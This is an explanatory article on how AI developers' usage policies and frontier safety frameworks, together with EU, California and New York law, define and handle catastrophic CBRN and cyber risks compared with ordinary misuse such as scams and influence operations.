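# Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks from frontier AI: capability thresholds and ordinary misuse

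## Two kinds of rules for AI misuse

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models publish two kinds of rules about dangerous use. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. A frontier safety framework describes abilities that would make a model dangerous on a large scale, and the stronger safeguards the developer thinks a model with those abilities needs. For example, if one user asks a chatbot for an email that poses as a bank and requests a password, and another asks for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the usage policy forbids both requests, but the framework covers only the second.

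### What each document does

A usage policy works much like the terms of service of a bank or a social network. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) applied to anyone who used the products and services of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The company has since replaced that edition, and the current policy's standards for all users begin with a ban on illegal activity. Anthropic's page about its safety practices (2026) gives fraud and incitement to violence as examples of the misuse its testers try out under the policy. According to ConductAtlas, a website that archives company terms, Anthropic monitors use and can block, slow down or permanently end a customer's access. Because the policy deals with conduct, the company revises it as it learns what people do with the models. The reasons for revision in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) include user feedback, new product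 features and enforcement priorities.

A frontier safety framework puts the duties on the developer. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs descriptions of dangerous abilities with safeguards and requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It covers only catastrophic risks, meaning harms on the scale of threatening human survival or destabilizing global systems (some laws set numerical minimums instead). Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise covers severe risks and leaves the rest to the company's other safety practices.

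A usage policy binds people who hold an account. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has no account to lose and may be able to remove the safeguards. Anthropic and Google therefore include protection against theft in their frameworks.

### Weapons requests break both sets of rules

Usage policies ban weapons as well as fraud. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the Anthropic usage policy that took effect on September 15, 2025 absolutely prohibits developing weapons of mass destruction. The framework determines when stronger protection must be in place and how good it must be, but doesn't add to the ban.

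One kind of rule takes effect when a model reaches a certain level of capability, even if no one has tried to misuse it. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, issued in April 2025, reports that the company had found none of its models capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even with safeguards off. By September 1, 2026, OpenAI had placed a model called Astra at the framework's highest level for cybersecurity, a designation that required stronger safeguards (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

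Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models past that threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that neither its products nor stolen weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this argument to rest on restricting the model's behavior or on quickly catching violations of the Usage Policy. In either case, the developer needs a strong case that users cannot reliably get around the measures. The threshold therefore raises the standard of proof for enforcing an existing ban, whereas the policy calls for no such argument about scam emails. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself, though it does not guarantee success against attackers who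 keep adapting.

OpenAI's handling of nuclear weapons is a useful check on this reading. In April 2025, the company removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks for which its framework sets formal thresholds. Its reasons were that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that there are large physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. OpenAI still continued to build safeguards against high-risk nuclear and radiological requests and to test whether its models refuse them.

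### The terms in plain words

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the models that qualify change. In April 2025 OpenAI gave its o1 and o3 models as examples, and neither would qualify today. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and can refer to weapons or to the risks they pose. The term is common in emergency planning, where a fire department might train a CBRN team to deal with all four kinds of contamination.

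A non-expert, or novice, is someone with at most a basic technical education in the relevant field. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In car repair, an engineering graduate who has never opened the hood of a car would be a novice.

Uplift is how much more such a person can do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose 100 beginners try to repair a car with a manual, a search engine and online videos, and 40 succeed. Another 100, equally inexperienced, get the same aids plus a chatbot, and 55 succeed. The uplift is the difference, 15 in every 100. Counting all 55 successes would exaggerate the chatbot's contribution, because about 40 of them would have happened without it.

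A model's measured uplift depends on which tools the comparison group may use. If those beginners already had last year's chatbot, the new one would appear to add less. OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, as its baseline. Google measures against a world without generative AI. With baselines like these, a model's measured uplift does not shrink just because competing models have become more helpful.

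Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models already make possible, does shrink in that case. If 54 of 100 beginners can already complete the repair with a rival's free chatbot, a new one that raises the number to 55 adds almost nothing, even though 15 more beginners succeed with it than with the manual and the videos.

Developers can use this reasoning to justify a release. Google considers whether another company already offers an equally capable model with less effective safeguards. OpenAI's policy lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor. But if several developers each make this argument about the others, together they can create a high level of risk while each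 claims to have added little. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. The company commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own share is small. When a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic also requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

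A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what general route, and what stands in the way. A family worried about burglary might plan for an opportunist who tries the back door while everyone is at work. The lock on that door is the barrier, so the family knows to check it. Similarly, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then asks what minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause harm along them.

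That minimum serves as a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a developer calls for stronger safeguards. Drone rules offer a harmless parallel. In the United States the owner of a recreational drone has to register it if it weighs more than 250 grams, however carefully they fly, and separate rules deal with reckless flying. Registration depends on the machine, as a frontier safety framework depends on the model. (Drones are a good deal easier to weigh than models are to test.)

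The last term, dual use, describes anything with both beneficial and harmful applications. A lock-picking class can help a locksmith or a burglar. In software, Anthropic contrasts developing ransomware, which has little or no legitimate defensive purpose, with searching for security flaws, which defenders need to do as much as attackers. Dual use is also why developers don't simply remove the dangerous abilities. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from the same scientific and technical abilities whose dangers it tracks.

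### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which credited other organizations for their responsible scaling policies and described the framework as just one piece of OpenAI's approach to safety (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since revised their texts. Anthropic issued a second version in October 2024 and a complete rewrite on February 24, 2026, and its current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Google published version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. OpenAI published version 2 on April 15, 2025. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework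 because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds in it. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. As of September 28, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

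Some companies also publish compliance documents that overlap with their voluntary frameworks. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet regulatory requirements, including SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May, which relates its practices to the California law and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anyone looking up a company's position on weapons or cyberattacks may need both kinds of document. The thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, cover chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic assesses cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons under its compliance framework instead.

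### A boundary that companies can move

The division between the two kinds of rules is partly a choice. In 2023 OpenAI put persuasion in its framework beside cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It defined the most serious level of persuasion risk as a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In April 2025 the company removed the category, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which it set as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now handle the risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and by watching for violations.

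Google, by contrast, keeps a threshold for harmful manipulation in its framework, though it labels the threshold exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage. Version 3.1 of the framework also made the two kinds of rules harder to tell apart by adding a lower tier of thresholds, one of which covers CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm, with proportionate safeguards.

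OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but thirteen months later it included harmful manipulation in the safety framework it wrote to address its legal obligations.

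## What counts as a catastrophic or systemic risk

No definition of a catastrophic or systemic risk has become standard. California counts a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at thousands of people, and the EU sets no number. OpenAI has two lists of risks because its definition differs from the EU's.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

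The EU's AI Act, whose definitions are reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from one model into products that other companies build on it.

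The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so an unlikely disaster can qualify. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. Its nearest indication of scale is in *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage that mentions chain reactions affecting "up to an entire city". The Act is more exact about when a harmful event that an AI system has led to counts as a "serious incident", and a single death is enough.

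Developers can comply with this part of the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which names four systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a nonprofit's online copy of the relevant part, describes them in these terms:

- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents, including by making it significantly easier for malicious actors to obtain or use such weapons, or by making the weapons significantly more damaging.
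- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: strategically distorting what people do or believe, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers that follow the Code must always assess these four risks and must also look for others. The Code's examples of what else to consider include major accidents, privacy, discrimination, public mental health and child sexual abuse material. Usage policies routinely cover many of these, but the Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced abilities. The Code also lists traits that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic. For instance, the harm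 might outpace countermeasures or be very hard to reverse, or a handful of people might be able to cause a disproportionate amount of it.

### California and New York

California's legislature chose numbers. SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the full text, contains the definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

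- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Helping a person is enough only in the case of CBRN weapons. In the case of a cyberattack, the model has to act largely on its own. Someone who directs a model through each step of a break-in therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage the break-in does. (The word "meaningful" leaves room for argument about a hacker who picks a target and then goes to bed.)

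The law also makes an exception for information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model). The exception covers a model that repeats what a library textbook explains, but not one that gives out information otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot. Developers therefore can't defend providing dangerous information solely on the grounds that other companies' models provide it too. Two other exceptions cover lawful activity of the federal government and harm involving other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

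Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. If an attack does $300 million of damage and the victim's shares lose $5 billion, the total under the law is $300 million.

Earlier drafts defined the risk differently. A California Assembly committee analysis of one draft gives the minimum number of victims as more than 100. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a version that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Another California Assembly analysis, of the nearly final bill, shows that legislators had widened the definition by lowering the minimum to more than 50 victims, and narrowed it by covering only harm from a single incident.

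New York will soon apply almost the same test. The governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article. The definition now in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) matches California's on the figures, the single-incident requirement, the model's behavior and the exceptions.

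### How the industry draws the line

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other safety measures, and says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

Severity is only one of five criteria. OpenAI tracks an area of capability, meaning that it tests for it at each major release and prepares safeguards, if the risk is:

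- plausible: someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm
- measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm
- severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area reaches the minimum above
- net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people using existing tools without frontier AI
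- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right

In 2025, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. Measurability is an odd criterion because it has nothing to do with how severe a danger is. A danger that nobody can yet test for goes into a separate research category, however severe it is. This may be partly why nuclear weapons are in that category, since OpenAI says it cannot fully study them without classified information.

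These criteria may change, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, surveyed its members' frameworks in 2025. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes four features of the risks that belong in these frameworks. The model must create heightened marginal risk, which excludes a model that is only about as useful as a search engine. The potential harm must be severe and large in scale. A credible pathway to that harm must exist, even if it is unlikely. The effects could be instantaneous or irreversible, leaving developers little time to react.

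The Forum's features overlap heavily with OpenAI's criteria but leave out measurability, so they could include a danger that OpenAI's criteria would leave in the research category. The Forum acknowledges that developers share no standard figure for severity, and gives tens of billions of dollars as the scale of economic damage it has in mind.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a general numerical threshold, and leaves legal definitions such as California's to separate documents. The policy is more specific about novel chemical and biological weapons, where the threshold concerns events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Without a general figure, the company avoids arguments over whether an attack would hurt 49 people or 51, but outsiders have a less precise standard to hold it to.

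Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals from June, instead recommends that lawmakers adopt a definition in line with SB 53. The two positions are compatible because a company can use judgment about its own priorities, while a developer facing penalties needs to know where its duties begin. OpenAI also uses two definitions. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, systemic risks include those of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. OpenAI says there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

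### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Minimum harm | Single incident or cumulative | Required role of the model | Listed domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No number; significant impact on the EU market | No single-incident rule; the impact must be able to spread at scale | The risk must be specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation; developers must look for others |
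| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident | Material contribution, through expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, unsupervised conduct or evading control | CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and certain other crimes, loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Single incident | Same as California | Same as California |
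| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No single-incident rule; the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy | Makes possible something that existing tools without frontier AI do not | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Frontier Model Forum | No fixed number; tens of billions of dollars as a guide | No single-incident rule; effects could be instantaneous or irreversible | Adds risk beyond that of existing tools | CBRN, advanced cyber threats, advanced autonomous behavior |
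| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No general number; COVID-19 as the comparison for novel weapons | No rule | Varies by threshold | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |

### Four hard cases

These definitions all concern what a model could cause, so they apply before anyone is harmed. The easiest way to compare them is to imagine an event and ask whether a model's ability to cause it or help cause it would count under each one.

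Suppose criminals use a model to cheat a million people out of slightly more than $1,000 each. The total passes $1 billion, and the list in California's SB 53 includes theft by false pretense. But a million thefts don't look like a single incident, and if people are running the operation, the model isn't acting without oversight. The argument for counting the fraud would be stronger if one model ran all of it unsupervised, because SB 53 doesn't define "incident". Legislators dropped the wording "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have fitted the case much more clearly. New York's law gives the same result.

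OpenAI's minimum is hundreds of times larger than the loss, and criminals ran mass fraud long before chatbots existed. The Forum's guide figure is also well above $1 billion, and the scams aren't a catastrophe in the plain sense Anthropic uses. The EU's definition comes closest to including them, because it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, and deceiving a large population with personalized messages resembles the Code's description of harmful manipulation. But the risk must also be specific to the most advanced models, so it probably isn't systemic if last year's free model writes equally good scam emails.

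**One hospital disabled by ransomware.** Locking a hospital's computers can endanger patients, but California and New York would count the attack as a catastrophic risk only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in losses. The model would also have to carry out the attack without meaningful human supervision. An attack would not meet that condition if a gang had a model write some of the code but chose the hospital and ran the attack itself.

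The Code's cyber category covers large-scale attacks. An attack on one hospital is probably too small to count, but a model that could disable hospitals across a country would be a clear example. If an AI system led to a patient's death, the death could still be a serious incident under the Act.

The attack on the hospital is also too small to meet the definitions used by OpenAI, the Forum and Anthropic. OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity because other cyberattacks could be large enough. The safeguards it builds against those attacks may well stop the hospital's attacker too.

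In 1995 a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, more than three times California's minimum. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would exclude a model's expert-level help with a similar attack today, because they count assistance only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A conventional bombing would qualify only on other grounds, such as a model committing the murders itself with no human oversight.

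OpenAI's framework excludes the plot because the number of victims is too low and because people can already carry out such attacks without frontier AI. The Forum's marginal-risk feature also weighs against including it, and the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover only chemical and biological weapons. The plot might count under the EU's rules, since the Code lists the ability to help people acquire non-CBRN weapons among the possible sources of systemic risk, and public security is one of the interests that the Act protects. A developer would still have to ask whether its model adds something that only the most advanced models can provide, and if it doesn't, the plot is a matter for usage policies and the police.

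**A persuasion campaign.** Suppose a group uses a model to send millions of voters messages tailored to their individual fears. The Code explicitly lists this kind of risk, so a developer that follows the Code must assess it even if nobody would die. The California and New York laws don't cover it, because swaying voters is not among the model behaviors they list and does not destroy property.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does, but it doesn't describe rising levels of persuasive capability as it does for weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI thinks watching for influence operations after release works better than testing a model's persuasive ability beforehand. This is reasonable because the danger depends so much on who is using the model and on whom, but it means nobody learns before release how persuasive the model is.

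The Forum does not list manipulation among the areas where its members are approaching consensus. It says that countries generally recognize the extreme risks in its members' frameworks, but that cultural factors might shape how people see other AI risks. Political persuasion seems a good example of these other risks. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it, and a persuasion campaign would have to destabilize global systems to count as catastrophic in the ordinary sense of the word.

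### Why the numbers differ so widely

Governments define "catastrophic" differently, even outside AI. The Frontier Model Forum notes that in the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, the word describes events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency refers to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" but gives no figure.

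The AI definitions probably differ in large part because they trigger different consequences. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish documents, assess risks and report incidents, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. These duties are light enough that a legislature can set a low minimum for harm. Under OpenAI's framework, a risk can stop a release and, at the highest level, halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If the company took these steps for every risk to more than 50 people, it would take them often. This explanation is partly a guess, since the legislature gave no reason in its findings for choosing 50.

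Anthropic uses its comparison with COVID-19, which killed millions of people, only in its threshold for newly invented weapons. For these weapons, the policy recommends protection against well-funded teams as well as amateurs. Anthropic's separate threshold for existing kinds of weapons does not require harm on the scale of a pandemic.

None of the minimums specifies how likely the harm must be, so they leave open how to weigh a remote chance of mass death against frequent small losses.

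A high minimum excludes less than it first appears to, because OpenAI applies its minimum to whole areas of capability rather than to each attack. A biological attack that would kill 300 people falls far short of OpenAI's minimum of thousands, though it would count as catastrophic under California's definition if a model gave expert-level help and the information wasn't already public. OpenAI still tracks biology because some biological attacks could kill thousands, and its safeguards also apply to help with smaller attacks. A high minimum can exclude an entire subject, as it did persuasion, when the subject's worst plausible case is too small, too slow or too hard to connect to a number of deaths.

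California's minimum is low by comparison, but the law's other conditions exclude many harms. It doesn't count harm that accumulates over many incidents, or harm from conventional weapons or cyberattacks that people direct themselves. It also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of what smaller models can do. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

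The EU's definition has a similar gap for a different reason. It ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and those abilities keep improving. On a strict reading, an ability could stop being high-impact once newer models surpass it, even if the older model is as dangerous as ever. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter favored a narrow scope. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute page, they say they assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's computing threshold, 10^25 operations, could soon cover hundreds of models, and suggested that the European Commission consider thresholds based on other factors, including capabilities. Anthropic's proposals to lawmakers also start from 10^25 operations, but add minimums for revenue or research spending. Anthropic expects dangerous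 models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capability may make more sense.

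## Why rare catastrophes are handled differently from common misuse

Developers expect some scams to get past their filters, and they put much of their effort into finding and banning the people responsible. With mass-casualty weapons, they try to prevent the model from helping at all, even if that inconveniences a larger number of honest users. The approaches differ in what a developer judges, when it acts and how many mistakes it can tolerate. Most of these differences follow from how often the harm happens and how bad a single case could be.

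### What developers report

Most of the misuse that developers write about is fraud, propaganda, surveillance and hacking. The volume of attempted abuse online is enormous. Between April 2024 and April 2025, according to Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025), the company stopped $4 billion in attempted fraud. It also blocked about 1.6 million attempts by bots to sign up for accounts every hour, or roughly 14 billion over the year. (These totals aren't limited to fraud that uses AI.)

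In cases reported by OpenAI, ChatGPT helped scammers write messages that were more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one scam whose operators often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine, and made contact by replying to their social media posts about golf. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to pose as law enforcement.

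Propaganda campaigns use the same tools. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, one of which produced comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the Russians ran a fake research center in Latin America. The center hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research rather than AI output.

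Hacking is growing too. Attackers were moving toward "industrial-scale" use of generative models in May 2026, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Microsoft (2026) expects attackers' use of AI to be among the most significant threats of the coming year.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers the widest range of cases, including cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biology, conventional weapons and the unauthorized copying of models. In the main scam case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people users met on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio mixed in roughly one real person for every three AI characters to handle tasks such as video calls.

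Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. They are more useful for seeing how a developer decides what to do.

### A request, an account or a model

Under a usage policy, a developer judges what a person is doing, and a single request often reveals too little. The dating app studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation showed that the studio was deceiving its customers for money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes looking for patterns of behavior instead of judging isolated exchanges.

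Even an account's whole history may not reveal misuse. People who misuse ChatGPT typically combine it with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes with other companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). The investigation of the Cambodian scammers began with a lead from WhatsApp. Accounts can also look innocent. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were writing software for attack drones that could choose their own targets, but eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work.

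Under a frontier safety framework, the developer assesses what a model can do to decide what protections it needs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all of the company's models, including those that only its staff use. Claude Opus 4.6 knew a lot about biology and chemistry, so Anthropic gave it stronger protections, including classifiers that check conversations in real time. Claude Sonnet 4 was noticeably weaker in these subjects and had less extensive protections. Two customers could therefore ask the same question and get different treatment because one had chosen the more capable model. This makes sense if the concern is how much the answer could help someone cause harm, though it would be a strange way to enforce a rule about conduct.

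### After an incident or before release

Developers can learn from ordinary misuse after it happens. Anthropic found people using Claude to develop conventional weapons, banned the accounts and used its findings to improve its safeguards. It also recently launched classifiers for requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development. This approach protects the first victims less than later ones, but developers can't foresee every scheme, and they can tolerate unforeseen incidents as long as each one is small.

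If the harm is a pandemic, the first incident may be the catastrophe, so the developer has to rely on tests to decide on protections before release. Tests clearly showed that Claude models from 2025, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic could no longer give that assurance for its 2026 models, so it launched Claude Fable 5 with tighter restrictions on biology as a precaution.

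The company acted because it could no longer show that the model was safe, even though it hadn't shown that the model was dangerous. This reverses the usual burden of proof. Developers normally let a customer keep an account until they find evidence of abuse, but they restrict a sufficiently capable model until there is evidence that it doesn't need the restrictions.

Precautions against rare catastrophes can look excessive afterward. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It took the protections into account when it made that rating, so the rating isn't an argument for removing them.

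### What a clean record proves

Scams are common enough that a developer can measure whether a safeguard works. If a company counts 100,000 scams one year and 80,000 the next, the drop is some evidence that its safeguard works, though it still has to check that scammers haven't just become harder to spot. Nobody can count AI-assisted pandemics like this, and the absence of any is weaker evidence that safeguards work than it seems.

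Several years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance, p, of happening each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)^10, which is about 5% when p is 26%. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only yearly chances above about 26%. ChatGPT has existed for only about four years, and four years without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly chances above about 53%.

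These figures are upper limits, not estimates. We would also see a decade without a catastrophe if the risk were zero, so a claim that the yearly chance is actually 26% needs other evidence.

Small changes in the risk are harder still to detect. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, about 90.4% of decades will pass without one. If a new model raises the chance to 1.1%, about 89.5% will. Lowering the upper limit on the yearly chance to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout. But developers release more capable models every few months, so a safe record with last year's models is weak evidence of how safe next year's will be.

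Developers and governments therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of models, studies of people using them, and expert opinion. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed more than 100 national security experts in 2026. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70% thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The result shows widespread concern, but "meaningfully" could describe very different increases in risk.

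### What one failure costs

Suppose criminals carry out 100,000 scams in a year and take $500 each time, for a total of $50 million. A filter that stops 90% of the scams reduces the loss to $5 million. The victims of the remaining 10,000 scams have a real grievance, but most people would call the filter a success.

Now suppose that a model raises the yearly chance of a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, and that the pandemic would cost $13.8 trillion, which is the International Monetary Fund's January 2022 projection of the global output lost to COVID-19 through 2024. The expected cost is 0.001 × $13.8 trillion, or $13.8 billion a year, not counting deaths. That is 276 times the loss from all the scams before any filtering.

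The result depends heavily on the inputs. No one has measured the 0.1 points, and 100,000 scams is a small number for global crime. If we replace the $50 million with the $4 billion in fraud attempts that Microsoft alone stopped in a year, a rise of about 0.03 percentage points would make the two sums equal. Someone who thinks the true rise is a hundred times smaller than that could reasonably conclude that fraud is the bigger problem. The calculation only shows that a tiny change in the chance of a huge loss can matter as much as many small losses.

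Expected cost also doesn't show whether losses come steadily or all at once. A bank can plan for $5 million of fraud each year and cover it from fees, but no one can set aside $13.8 trillion for a catastrophe. Most years would bring no loss at all, which makes it tempting to cut spending on prevention.

The filter also has to meet a different standard. Suppose it has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, independent of the others. Someone who tries ten times then has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. A scammer who gets through once makes $500, and the developer has a good chance of catching the pattern before the hundredth attempt. For someone trying to build a weapon that could start a pandemic, one success might be enough, although a useful answer is a long way from a working weapon. So a developer can accept a scam filter that usually works, but wants much stronger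 evidence about safeguards against weapons.

### Whether anyone can undo the harm

Banks can sometimes recover stolen money, and a developer can stop the next scam by closing an account. But no one can recall a virus once it is spreading between people, or make a person forget instructions that a model has already given them.

Plenty of ordinary misuse is irreversible too. Anthropic found a customer, probably an independent consultant, who was using Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a file on the user of any number. The design removed a check for the court orders that Malian law requires for some of these records. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the design work, but the platform runs on the agency's own computers with other models and continued to operate.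 Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, according to the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, and banning the account can't undo any abduction the platform leads to.

Irreversibility alone therefore can't separate catastrophic risks from ordinary misuse. The frameworks address harm that is both irreversible and so large that society has no chance to respond after the first few cases. The surveillance platform could ruin many lives, but courts, journalists and foreign governments would still have time to oppose it.

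### Users blocked by mistake

Every filter blocks some honest users, and how many a developer should accept depends on the harm the filter prevents. Suppose each mistaken block wastes $1 of an honest user's time. If a scam costs its victim $500, a filter that blocks more than 500 honest requests for every scam it stops does more harm than good. By the same reasoning, a filter that removed the 0.1-point rise in pandemic risk would be worth up to 13.8 billion mistaken blocks a year.

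This illustration overstates the case for the filter. A scientist who can't get help with a vaccine loses much more than a dollar, and so might the patients who need it. The illustration also assumes the filter removes the whole risk, which nobody can promise. Still, it shows why developers tolerate mistakes in a weapons filter, including refusals of legitimate biology questions, that they wouldn't tolerate in a filter for suspicious emails.

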